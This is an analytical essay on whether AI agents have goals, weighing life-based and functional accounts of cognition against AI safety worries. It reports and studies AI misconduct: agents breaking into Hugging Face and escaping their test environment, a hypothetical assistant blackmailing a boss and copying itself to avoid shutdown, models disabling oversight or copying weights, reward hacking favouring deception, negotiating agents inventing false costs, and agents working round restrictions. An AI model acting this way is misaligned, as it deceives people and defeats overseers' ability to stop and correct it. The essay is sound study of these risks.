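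*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes how to test for content-based representation. A system that works with content should respond to that content even where the statistics of its training text favor a different answer. For example, it should draw the same conclusions from "A and B" as from "B and A", even if one order is much more common in print. The article cites work from 2024 that found language models sensitive to wording and order in ways that followed the statistics rather than the logic. It treats this as consistent with a lack of content-based representation, but not as proof. The findings come from models of 2024 or earlier, so researchers would have to repeat the tests to learn about later ones.

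Keshet makes a similar claim about models that take in pictures as well as text. He cites studies in which the models relied mostly on the text and made little use of the pictures. A tester could show such a model a photograph of a blue banana and ask what colour it is. If the model answers "yellow", it is relying on what people usually write about bananas.

Some evidence suggests that language models do represent facts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Othello experiment and a study that found information about places and times arranged in an orderly way inside Llama-2, one of Meta's language models. But it warns that a match between internal states and facts doesn't show that a model represents those facts, because two models can have similarly arranged states while responding to different properties.

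Testers would have to look at an agent's actions to find out whether it could be dangerous in an unfamiliar setting. Suppose an agent has to keep a program running on a computer where, according to an accurate manual, "shutdown" only closes a log file and "tidy" switches the computer off. An agent that tracks what the commands do will avoid "tidy", while one that goes by the usual associations of the words will avoid "shutdown" and sooner or later use "tidy", switching the computer off. If the agent succeeds in 95 out of 100 trials with ordinary names and 93 out of 100 with the misleading ones, it is tracking what the commands do. If its successes drop from 95 to 20, it is mostly following the words.

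Searle, Keshet, and Cappelen and Dever could all accept either result, because the test measures what the agent can do. The result would apply only to similar tasks, since an agent might track computers well but people badly.

An agent also doesn't have to track everything to cause trouble. METR found that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were wrong about their scorer, but they still tracked enough of the software to get in.

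## The objection that only living systems have goals

Some biologists and cognitive scientists think that goals come from vulnerability. In their view, a system has goals of its own only if it has to keep itself in existence, and no present AI system has to do that. A bacterium that swims away from food for too long dies, but if the agents that broke into Hugging Face had failed, the model they ran on would have been the same afterwards.

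### How a living system comes to have goals

The objection starts from autopoiesis, or self-production, a term that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains how it works in a single cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into their working shapes only if the chemical conditions inside the cell are right. The cell maintains those conditions by controlling what passes through its membrane, which it builds from these proteins and fats. Each process depends on the others, so if one stops for long, the cell breaks down.

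Life-based theories derive goals from this in four steps:

1. A self-producing system constantly uses up energy and materials. If it can't replace them, it ceases to exist.
2. So some conditions are good for the system and others are bad for it, whatever any observer thinks.
3. Some of these systems detect the difference and change what they do in response.
4. To regulate itself in this way is what it is for a system to have goals.

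Varela and Andreas Weber argued in 2002 that self-production gives living things purposes of their own. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added that self-production isn't enough without adaptivity, because by itself it only separates existing from not existing. Suppose a cell dies if its energy store falls below 10 units, and the store is at 40 and losing 5 units a minute. The cell has six minutes left, but it is still producing itself just as it did with 60 units. For the loss to count as things getting worse for the cell, the cell has to be able to respond before it reaches the limit, and this ability is what Di Paolo called adaptivity. Bacteria have it, since a bacterium that senses food getting scarcer changes direction until the concentration rises again.

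Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe ideas like adaptivity as extensions of the original theory of autopoiesis, or perhaps departures from it. Their approach, enactivism, explains minds through the activity of living bodies. Thompson's *Life and mind* (2004) also linked autopoiesis to Varela's research on conscious experience, so the claims that AI systems aren't alive and that they aren't conscious often go together in this tradition.

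Step 2 doesn't obviously follow from step 1. A candle flame goes out when the wax runs out, but hardly anyone would say that wax is good for the flame. Jaeger's account suggests that cells are different because they use energy to build the structures that direct its flow, whereas a flame lasts only while energy happens to flow through it. The flame also does nothing to find more wax. A sceptic can accept this difference, and accept that a cell will die without sugar, but still deny that it therefore ought to get any. Barrett asks whether the theory brings genuine purpose back into biology or only explains in a more sophisticated way why living things seem to have it. If it only explains the appearance, a bacterium's purpose is no more genuine than a torpedo's.

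### Three conditions for being an agent

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, proposed three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by making its own membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.
- Interactional asymmetry: at least some of the time, the system changes the terms on which it and its surroundings affect each other.
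- Normativity: it makes these changes according to a norm that comes from its own organisation, so it can succeed or fail. Planets can't fail to follow the laws of nature.

They support the individuality condition with a regress. If a system were an agent only because an observer had picked it out, that observer would already have to be an agent, picked out by another observer, and so on. But the regress stops as soon as one observer, such as a person, picks herself out, so the argument shows only that some agents must pick themselves out.

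The asymmetry condition took more work. Barandiaran and colleagues first considered saying that an agent supplies the energy for what happens. But a gliding bird is acting even though the wind carries it. They also considered measuring which side has more statistical influence on events. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way, and gravity dominates both descents. They settled on these equations:

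dS/dt = F<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)

dE/dt = G<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)

Δp = H<sub>T</sub>(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. Q stands for all the conditions that shape how they affect each other, p for the conditions that the system can change, and T for the period in which it changes them. The equations for S and E have the same form, since how each state changes depends on both. The environment has no equation corresponding to the one for p. For example, a diver uses her muscles to leave solid ground for free fall, and then gravity pulls her down. Someone standing on a cliff edge that crumbles falls just as far, but he didn't bring about the change.

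The conditions give these results for some simple cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell with water seeping through its membrane | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a tremor from Parkinson's disease | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
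| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An AI agent built on a language model would not meet the individuality or normativity conditions. Engineers decide which model, instructions and tools make up the agent, and its norms come from a prompt or from training. It comes closest to meeting the asymmetry condition, because it can open a network connection or install a program and so change what will affect it later.

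However, Barandiaran and colleagues say that the organisation they require "is not restricted to living organisms". An agent in their sense helps to sustain itself by regulating its dealings with its surroundings. They allow norms to come from self-sustaining psychological or cultural patterns as well as from bodily needs. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from simple cell-like systems to human autonomy, and still bases it on systems that must keep taking in energy to last. On this account, a machine with no living cells could therefore have goals of its own if it maintained itself in the right way.

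### Purposes imposed from outside

Jaeger goes further and thinks it extremely unlikely that AI systems will become agents as long as they are algorithms running on present kinds of computer. An organism sets its own goals, mainly to stay alive, while an algorithm works towards goals that somebody else has set and doesn't have to do anything to persist. Someone can store a program, delete it and load it again years later, and it will work as well as before.

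He says that the natural agency of organisms "does not require any cognition or intention". He thinks a bacterium has it, although he says that a single cell has no cognitive capabilities. If he is right, step 2 of the critics' argument is false, because bacteria have goals without being cognitive. He also holds that AI systems can't have cognition like an animal's because they lack agency, whereas the critics infer that AI systems lack goals because they lack cognition. To use his view as support, critics would have to argue that goals require life rather than cognition.

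Jaeger grants that AI systems can have purposes, choose between tasks without human intervention, and model parts of the world, as a self-driving car's software models traffic. A system with these abilities already has much of what the inference to instrumental goals requires. He sets the larger danger aside mainly because he thinks general AI is very unlikely, which is a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do. He still thinks that narrower systems can be dangerous and that regulation is urgent.

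In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses evolution to reach a similar view of AI goals. Natural selection removes animals that eat poisonous berries. An animal that spits out anything bitter is less likely to die this way, so its sense of taste does in advance what selection would otherwise do later. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors". Organisms have accumulated many of them, including pain, fear and smell. People also choose goals by consciously comparing possible futures.

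A language model has no mechanism that evolved to keep it alive. Its preferences come from human texts and from feedback in training, and its goals come from users' prompts. Heylighen calls it "allotelic", meaning its goals come from others. Because people select AI systems for being useful, he expects them to obey and flatter their users rather than dominate them. He takes the flattery seriously because chatbots have encouraged delusions and even suicide in some users.

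These arguments do remove one reason for fear, the inference that intelligent machines will want to survive and compete for power because intelligent animals do. If animals have these drives because natural selection favoured them, intelligence alone is no reason to expect them in a machine. But the arguments don't rule out assigned goals, or anything a system does to reach them. Life-based theories deny that AI systems choose their own ends, but Bostrom's argument requires only that they choose means.

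### An assistant that tries to save its user's job

Heylighen himself gives an example of this. A user who is about to lose his job asks an AI assistant for help. The assistant might look for incriminating information about the user's boss and use it to blackmail the boss into keeping him on. The user set the goal but meant no harm and didn't ask for blackmail. The assistant wants nothing for itself and would blackmail the boss only as a means to its assigned goal.

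The assistant could acquire the goal of staying in operation in the same way. Suppose the company will shut down the assistant on Friday when it closes the user's account, but the boss won't make a final decision about the user's job until Monday. If the assistant can predict this, it has a reason to copy itself to another computer before Friday, but only as a means of saving the user's job. The system in the shutdown example had a similar reason to disable its switch.

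Heylighen's remedy is guardrails, meaning training the model to refuse such things. He thinks this can prevent obvious wrongs like blackmail, though he admits nobody can guarantee that users won't find ways around it. He may be right about how well guardrails will work, but that depends on the training, not on whether the assistant is alive.

Miehling and colleagues report a milder case, in which an agent in a simulated workplace couldn't find a particular user, so it gave another user that person's name. They also cite tests in which models disabled an oversight mechanism that interfered with a goal, or tried to copy their own weights, the numbers that make up the model. These controlled simulations are evidence that assigned goals can lead to such actions, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

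Heylighen predicts that if the electricity supply failed, an AI system would stop and do nothing to restore it. To test this, someone could warn an agent that the power is about to fail and give it control of a backup supply. The agent would finish its task before the failure in only half the trials. If it never turns on the backup, the prediction is correct. If it does so only when its task is unfinished, it is keeping itself running in order to finish the task. If it does so in both kinds of trial, it has a more general tendency to keep itself running, although this could be a habit from training.

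His one large exception suggests that a survival drive needn't come from self-production. He warns against letting AI agents copy themselves, because if the copies varied, the variants that spread best would become more common and might compete with people for electricity. He compares them to computer viruses, which copy themselves but have no metabolism and don't make the computers they run on. Selection for spreading would produce the drive in this case, whether or not the agents were alive in the theory's sense.

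Ordinary training might also favour persistence. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as a kind of selection in which successful responses survive. Suppose a developer rewards an agent only for finishing tasks, and faults interrupt 10% of the tasks. An agent that restarts itself after every fault can finish all its tasks, while an equally able one that waits for help finishes 90%. Training would favour restarting, even though the developer was selecting only for usefulness.

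### Values learned from text

Heylighen also argues that language models can't acquire human knowledge without acquiring human values, because they learn both from the same texts. A model asked to continue the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will probably add "morally wrong" and almost certainly not "a type of motor sport". If someone asks it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will propose machinery and materials. He puts the probability that it will propose using human flesh at zero. The model chooses each step because it is plausible in the context, so the final goal alone never determines the means.

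The argument doesn't depend on whether a system is alive. If it works, it works equally well for a living creature that learned from the same texts, and it gives no reassurance about a machine that learned only by trial and error. It is a reasonable argument against the more bizarre scenarios, because a model that has learned from billions of human documents is much less likely to propose something monstrous than a system whose only goal is to make more paperclips.

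News reports, histories and novels contain plenty of blackmail, however, and it would be a plausible next step in a story about a desperate employee. Heylighen says that published texts seldom contain criminal plans and usually condemn crimes. But if this were enough to keep a model from blackmail, the assistant in his example wouldn't need guardrails. He also says that a model's answers to different prompts may seem to express inconsistent values. A model could therefore condemn blackmail in a conversation about ethics and still resort to it during a long task.

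Even a very unlikely action becomes a concern if a model has enough opportunities to take it. Suppose the chance of a seriously harmful step is 1 in 10,000 each time, independently of the other steps. In a task of 20 steps, the chance of at least one such step is about 0.2%. In 20,000 steps it is about 86%:

1 − 0.9999<sup>20,000</sup> ≈ 0.86

Reinforcement learning may also change what a model learned from texts. Heylighen himself describes reward hacking, in which a system gets its reward through a loophole without doing what its designers intended. If a loophole involves deception and brings more reward than honest work, continued training will favour deception. The good start a model got from texts then protects people only as long as later training doesn't undo it.

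### Too many possibilities to maximise

His other argument against Bostrom uses the frame problem, the problem of how a system can find what is relevant without examining everything that might be. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences of moves. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>2000</sup> possible 500-word answers. No computer could ever evaluate all the possibilities in either case.

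Heylighen concludes that a system that ignored everything except its utility function would be overwhelmed. The task would be even harder if the system tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. It would have to consider termites, rust, floods, sunspots and much else, and its solutions would interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal would stop the termites but introduce rust.

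This too applies to living and non-living systems alike. Animals can't examine every possibility either, and Heylighen thinks they cope because their values direct their attention. The numbers show that nobody can find the best possible plan by checking every plan, but an agent doesn't need the best plan to do something dangerous. Chess programs beat people by searching a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. A system couldn't remove every obstacle to its goal, but it might easily remove one, such as a person about to switch it off.

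Heylighen objects that shortcuts like those used in chess programs usually work in only one field. But he says that language models have avoided the frame problem across a wide range of subjects by going straight to plausible next steps. A developer could combine this ability with a fixed goal by having a language model generate five plausible plans and another program select the one predicted to produce the most paperclips. The system would then have to evaluate five plans instead of 10<sup>2000</sup>. If the plan predicted to produce the most paperclips involved cheating a supplier, the program would select it.

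His best answer is that a model with human values wouldn't suggest cheating the supplier. That may often be true, but then the protection would come from the model's learned values, and the frame problem would add little.

Jaeger also appeals to the frame problem, but he thinks no algorithm can solve it, while Heylighen thinks language models get around it. Although both start from autopoiesis, they disagree about what present AI systems can do. Finding out which of them is right requires looking at how those systems perform.

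### How the claims compare with agents in 2026

Jaeger says organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, so they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. Algorithms, he says, exist in a "small world", where people have defined everything in advance and nothing is hidden. He lists seven components of general intelligence. In his view, algorithms can reason, solve problems and, to some extent, learn, but they can't use common sense, set their own goals, deal with ambiguity or find new ways to represent what they know.

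He concluded in 2023 that AI systems would depend on people to mediate their effects on the world for the foreseeable future. He also thought it extremely unlikely that an autonomous general AI would operate outside the environment its makers had prepared. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't general AI by his definition. But nobody directed them when they got out of their test environment, and their mistake about the scorer shows that something important was hidden from them.

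Jaeger could answer that the agents dealt with the world only through human-built interfaces and a fixed set of symbols. This is true, but a telegraph clerk also receives every message in a fixed set of letters, and the messages can still be ambiguous or false. If an agent's world is small only in the sense that its symbols are fixed, that world can still have effects that nobody prepared for.

Some evidence also fits Jaeger's view that loosely defined problems are especially hard for AI systems. Heylighen cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues in which AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. The study covered two cases, so it is only an early indication. But an agent that is poor at research can still be good enough at finding security flaws to break into a server.

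Heylighen also claims that language models "are only active while they are processing an input". This is correct for a model on its own, but in an agent each result feeds into the next input, so there may be hardly any gap between inputs. The agents in the July incident kept working like this for days. He adds that deleting a conversation removes every trace of what happened in it, but the messages and files that those agents sent one another remained available outside any single agent's record.

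Even long periods of inactivity wouldn't rule out a goal. A chess program that plays by post and runs only when a card arrives may do nothing for a week, but an opponent who expects it to play for a win will still predict its next move better than one who doesn't. Heylighen uses the claim that models are inactive between inputs mainly to argue that they have no feelings, because there is then no ongoing activity for an event to disturb. Whether models have feelings is a separate question from what their behaviour is directed at.

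### Whether assigned goals are more brittle

A stronger enactivist reply is that a goal's origin may affect how well it survives a change of circumstances. An organism needs to maintain itself in every situation, including those none of its ancestors met. Its mechanisms also restrain one another. For example, a hungry animal that hears a twig crack may stop approaching its food and run.

An assigned goal covers only what a designer, a training process or a user has specified. If the specification stops fitting the situation, the system suffers no harm, so it may have nothing to alert it to the change. Heylighen says that the preferences of AI systems lack the persistence and flexibility of biological values, and Jaeger calls a language model's autonomy inflexible. If they are right, AI agents will tend to lose track of their goals in unfamiliar settings, and arguments that predict they will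 pursue a goal determinedly against resistance would exaggerate the danger.

An experiment could test this reply. Suppose an agent has to keep the plants in a greenhouse healthy, and its instructions add that it should hold the temperature at 20 degrees. The experimenter then replaces the plants with a species that dies above 15 degrees and labels the pots to say so. An agent with a flexible grasp of its goal will lower the temperature or ask what to do, while a brittle one will keep the greenhouse at 20 degrees as the plants die. The agent loses nothing either way, so if it adapts in many tests like this one, a system can pursue a goal flexibly without its own existence being at stake.

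Living systems can be brittle too. Heylighen mentions animals that eat a poisonous fruit because it is sweet. Natural selection removes animals that keep making such mistakes, but this improves the species over generations and doesn't help the individual animal. Developers make a similar correction when they retrain a model after a failure, and they can do it much faster. The comparison therefore favours living systems less than it first appears to.

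Brittleness would not necessarily make an AI agent safe either. When its goal no longer fits the situation, the agent may stop or ask for help, but it may also keep acting skilfully towards something else, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin to the end of the level. A developer who hopes that brittle goals will limit the damage has to find out which the agent does.

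## Whether the dispute over "cognitive" changes any prediction

Enactivists who say that assigned goals are brittle are making a prediction, and an AI agent could prove them wrong by continuing to run a greenhouse well when conditions change. Searle's followers can say that a computer has no real goals and still expect it to do exactly what everyone else expects. Both groups deny that AI systems are cognitive, so we can't infer from that denial alone whether someone expects an AI system to behave differently.

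### Forbidding the word

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) proposes a way to find out. It starts with William James's story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it but never gets behind it. The people arguing agree about these movements and disagree only about which of them "go round" requires.

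Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His test has three steps:

1. Forbid the contested word and its synonyms.
2. Ask the parties for a sentence they still disagree about, where agreeing on it would help to settle the original question.
3. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

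Two people who disagree about whether a fire was arson can stop using the word and still disagree about whether somebody lit it on purpose. Astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet will find it hard to say what they disagree about without using the word "planet". Whether a disagreement remains without the word depends on the people as well as the sentence, since another pair might agree on how the fire started and disagree only about what the law calls arson.

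The test has an exception. Two people may agree on everything about a mouse's brain and behaviour but disagree about whether it is conscious. They can't state their disagreement without "conscious", "experience" or a similar word, but Chalmers thinks it is real. He calls this a bedrock dispute, and thinks some moral disputes are too. He notes that Dennett holds that no real question remains once people agree about what the mouse can do. So if a critic uses "cognitive" to mean "conscious", the test can't show that the dispute is only verbal. But if the two sides agree on everything the system will do, their dispute is not about its behaviour.

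Cohnitz (2020) says in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Before anyone does that with the dispute over "cognitive", they should check whether it changes any prediction about a particular AI system.

### One agent and three marks

Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026), a law article, describes a suitable case. An AI agent had to build a server, a program that answers requests from other programs, and make it check who sent each request. Over 50 trials, the test environment produced varying mixtures of missing software, denied file access, network port conflicts and settings that became corrupted halfway through. The agent almost never just repeated a failed command. It changed its plan, and sometimes switched to another programming language. In some trials it gave up, but it never replaced the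 task with a different one.

The agent finished more often when it faced all four kinds of trouble at once than when the trouble was mild. Gervais and Nay think this was because small repairs could not work, so the agent dropped its first approach entirely.

Other people should repeat these experiments before anyone relies on them. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, designed and ran them and first evaluated the results, with little human direction. The number of trials is also small. An agent that switched tasks 6% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never switching in 50 trials.

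Philosophers would classify this agent differently depending on which mark of the cognitive they accept:

| Proposed mark | Does the agent have it? | What follows from that alone about a new obstacle | What someone who accepts the mark can predict after seeing the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life: the system continually produces itself | No | Nothing definite, though many enactivists would add that its pursuit of the task will be brittle | It will usually try another route, but may lose track of the purpose of the task in an unfamiliar setting |
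| Underived content: its states have meaning that nobody assigned | Critics say no; others say this depends on the theory of content | Nothing | It will usually try another route |
| Function: it uses information about results to choose between means | Apparently yes | It will try another route if it can find one | It will usually try another route |

The predictions in the last column are similar because everyone has seen the same trials. The functional mark seems more useful than the others, but an observer can apply it only after watching the agent change its plan in response to failures. By then, the observer already knows what the label "cognitive" would predict.

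If the parties stop using the word "cognitive", they can still agree that the agent doesn't make its own parts, that people gave it its task, and that error messages lead it to change its plan. If they also expect the same behaviour in every new situation, they disagree only about which of these facts deserves the name "cognition", or about consciousness. But many of them will find that they expect different behaviour.

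### What the parties may still disagree about

Programmers have written a great deal about how to fix all four kinds of trouble. Someone who thinks that language models only follow patterns in text can therefore accept the results and still expect the agent to fail when nobody has written about the trouble it meets. Testers could settle this disagreement about capability much as they would with the misleadingly named commands, by giving the agent a manual for an invented programming language and comparing how often it recovers from faults there and in a familiar language. If it seldom recovers in the invented one, an unfamiliar kind of safeguard might stop it.

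The parties may also disagree about persistence. An enactivist may expect the agent to give up early because it has nothing at stake. A reader of Bostrom may expect it to continue as long as it predicts a reasonable chance of success. The trials don't settle this, because Gervais and Nay's count of zero includes switches to a different task but not decisions to stop. The trials also don't show what the agent would do if nobody needed the server any more. Testers could tell the agent this halfway through, much as psychologists devalue a rat's food, and see whether it stops building.

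For safety, the most important disagreement is over whether an agent that works round software faults will also work round restrictions that people set. One of the faults in the trials was a refusal of access to a file. There it was just an obstacle, but in a company the same message may appear because somebody decided that the agent should not read the file. An agent that treats every refusal as a fault will look impressively persistent in the trials but may break the company's rules, whereas one that recognises a deliberate restriction may stop and ask for permission.

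People can state all these disagreements without the word "cognitive", and accepting a particular mark of the cognitive doesn't commit anyone to an answer. For example, an enactivist can expect the agent to work around people's restrictions, and someone who accepts the functional mark can expect it to respect those restrictions.

### If cognitive systems form a unified kind

The label "cognitive" could still be useful as evidence. Chalmers's test gives its clearest results when the parties already agree about everything else, and he allows that facts about words can have some bearing on other questions that are still open.

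He takes an example from *Moby Dick*, in which Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, although he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. Ishmael and the biologist Linnaeus, who disagreed, may differ only about the word "fish". But a sailor who knew nothing about a whale's anatomy could learn a lot from hearing that whales are mammals. He could infer that they breathe air and feed their young on milk, because mammals share these features.

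If cognitive systems form a unified kind in a similar way, learning that an AI system belongs to it would justify some inferences from people and animals to the system. Imagine an observer who has seen the server-building agent work round software faults and wants to know whether it will also work round a person's order to stop. The two probabilities to compare are:

P(works round the order | trials, cognitive)

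P(works round the order | trials, not cognitive)

If the observer puts the two probabilities at 0.6 and 0.1, and thinks the agent is as likely to be cognitive as not, the overall probability is 0.35. Finding out whether the agent is cognitive would then raise it to 0.6 or lower it to 0.1, which could decide whether anyone should use the agent. If both probabilities are 0.35, finding out would not change the overall probability.

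For the two probabilities to differ for a good reason, four things have to be true:

- The features of cognitive systems go together because of some common cause. Jade, for comparison, turned out to be two different minerals, so a jeweller who knows the chemistry of one piece can't safely infer that of another.
- The same cause operates in the AI system.
- The feature to be predicted, here working round an order to stop, is one of the features that this cause produces.
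- People can tell whether the system is cognitive without first testing for that feature.

None of these is certain, and the third looks especially doubtful. Animals that are good at getting round obstacles also tend to resist capture. But if natural selection gave them that resistance, as Heylighen's account suggests, a system could share their problem-solving ability without resisting capture. Cognitive scientists also work in several traditions that use "cognition" differently, which is some reason to doubt that a common cause exists.

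The debate about plants shows how the label "cognitive" can affect predictions. In *Are plants cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo report Fred Adams's view that plants and bacteria are incapable of cognition because they respond to the here and now in a hardwired, inflexible way. They answer with evidence that plant behaviour is in many ways analogous to animal behaviour. So the disagreement is partly about how flexible plants are, which experiments can help settle.

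A critic could not use this criterion to deny that the server-building agent is cognitive, because the agent responded flexibly to failures. The critic could deny it on other grounds, such as a lack of underived content, an objection that Lee reports is also made to plant cognition in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*. But an agent that lacks underived content could still be flexible, so the critic could not predict that it will be inflexible from its being "not cognitive" in that sense.

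*Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren't cognitive* (Colaço, 2022) defends research on plant cognition, but reports that critics also accuse this research of equivocating between cognition and mere information processing. The same mistake could lead people to exaggerate the danger of AI. They might call an agent cognitive because it processes information, then expect it to have everything else that human cognition includes, such as a fear of death.

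In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, so that language models might have limited states resembling beliefs and desires. If cognition also varied in this way, calling an agent "cognitive" would be even less useful for predicting its behavior. An agent might respond very accurately to new information but pursue different aims in different conversations. Knowing its accuracy would then be little help in predicting whether it will keep to an aim, and an observer would need to know how consistent it is.

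### Definitions that start from goals

So far, attributing goals to a system has depended on whether it counts as cognitive, but some definitions reverse this order. Adams and Garrison, in *The Mark of the Cognitive* (2013), tie cognition to actions that we explain by the system's reasons. Elpidorou, in *Reasoning about the Mark of the Cognitive*, quotes their statement that a cognitive system does one thing in order to achieve another, and represents both the goal and the strategy internally. The reasons must also be the system's own. A plant may turn its leaves towards the light for an evolutionary reason, but that reason is part of an explanation of the species, not of the individual plant.

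Adams and Garrison use this condition to exclude plants, bacteria, slime moulds and robots that collect drink cans. They say such a robot doesn't know what a can is, even if it reliably detects one by shape and colour.

Under Adams and Garrison's definition, evidence that an AI system has goals would help to show that it is cognitive. For example, researchers might find a state inside the server-building agent that represents the finished server, change that state, and see the agent build something else. That would be evidence that the agent represents a goal, but it would not be enough to show that the agent is cognitive, because the definition also requires a represented strategy and reasons that are the agent's own.

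A critic who relies on this definition risks arguing in a circle. To show that AI systems are not cognitive, the critic might say that they have no goals represented within them. But the critic is trying to prove that AI systems have no goals, and so can't assume it as a premise. The critic could avoid the circle by testing for represented goals experimentally and finding none. The evidence against goals would then come from the experiments, and the claim that AI systems are not cognitive would add nothing to it.

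People who think that AI systems have goals can make the same mistake in reverse, by arguing that an agent has goals, that it is therefore cognitive, and that it therefore has goals. They may also change the meaning of "goal" during the argument. The 50 trials are evidence that the agent's behaviour is directed at an outcome, but not that it represents that outcome or acts for reasons of its own.

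Behaviour can be directed without being done for reasons. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* describes actions that are intelligent ways of achieving a purpose, although the agent may not be aware of having reasons for them. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why something happens from the reasons for which an agent acts. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping explains his absence, but he didn't stay away for that reason. A robot's programming and surroundings likewise explain what it does without showing that it acts for reasons.

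Elpidorou argues that Adams and Garrison's own argument is also circular. They say that bacteria are not cognitive because chemistry explains their movements, and reasons of the bacteria's own do not. This follows only if everything cognitive acts for reasons, which is what Adams and Garrison are trying to establish. If they instead assumed that bacteria are not cognitive, their examples would not persuade anyone who doubts it. Adams and Garrison (2014) defended their account in a reply also called *The Mark of the Cognitive*.

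Elpidorou also argues that the condition is too strict. Carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the visual system of a patient known as DF, who could no longer tell by looking whether lines were horizontal or vertical. When researchers showed her a slot at various angles, she could not report its angle, but she could put a card through it without much difficulty. Her beliefs and desires explain why she tried, but not why she succeeded, since she apparently had no belief about the angle. Elpidorou still thinks her behaviour was cognitive.

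Whichever side is right about the word "cognitive", someone who predicted DF's performance only from what she could report would have expected her to fail. Similarly, an observer who relies only on an AI agent's written reasoning could underestimate what the agent can do.

The biologist Michael Levin counts pursuing a goal as a form of cognition. On his view, as on Dennett's, the critics are right that only cognitive systems have goals, but any AI system shown to pursue a goal is cognitive. This isn't circular as long as we have evidence of the goal before we call the system cognitive. But calling it cognitive then means only that it pursues a goal, and gives us no further reason to expect it to resemble an animal.

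### Moral status, blame and legal intent

Even where the answer makes no difference to prediction, it may matter for other reasons. Chalmers accepts that disputes over words can be important in law, where classifying a relationship as a marriage or a killing as a murder may change people's lives. Disputes about consciousness can matter morally even if they concern nothing an observer could predict. Shevlin describes a close connection between consciousness and moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count for their own sake. If the server-building agent were conscious, deliberately frustrating it in 50 trials might have wronged it, though it might have behaved exactly the same way without being conscious.

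Gervais and Nay argue that the law can deal with an AI system's intentions without deciding whether it has a mind. They describe legal intent as a tool for deciding when an agreement is binding, who deserves blame and who should bear a risk. In a 1954 American case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because a reasonable person would have taken his words and conduct seriously. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent, usually by attributing to the company what its employees knew or intended.

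Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality therefore makes little difference here, in their view, because the law has never required intent to be original. They think an AI system should not be a legal person with rights and duties, but that people often confuse this question with whether a court should treat what the system did as intentional for a particular purpose, such as enforcing a contract. On the second question, they would have courts consider how independently the system acted, how persistently it pursued its objective, whether its makers designed it to win people's trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was.

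Gervais and Nay's second experiment shows why the dispute might matter. Two AI agents, one for the buyer and one for the seller, negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions and invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. Under American law, a company is generally responsible for false statements that its agent makes within the authority it was given. Gervais and Nay would apply the same rule to an AI agent, so the company could not escape liability by arguing that software cannot lie.

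Gervais and Nay don't extend this to blaming the system. They see no point in finding a machine guilty if nobody can punish, deter or shame it. They think a criminal court should instead ask whether the people who deployed the system consciously ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so it matters what those people could predict. A company that has seen its agent work round every obstacle in testing will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know the agent might work round a restriction. Gervais and Nay compare this to the law on animals, which can hold an owner liable for harm done by an animal known to be dangerous without deciding what the animal intended.

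Gervais and Nay deny that treating a system's acts as intentional makes it a person under another name, because a finding of intent applies only to a particular area of law. A court could hold a company to terms that its AI agent negotiated without concluding that the agent could own property or commit a crime. Gervais and Nay regard this variation between areas of law as an advantage, and it probably is one for settling legal responsibility. But it makes a court's finding of intent poor evidence of what the system will do next. The court may have based the finding partly on the users' vulnerability or on what the other party reasonably believed, so an engineer would still have to test the system to find out whether it would do the same again.
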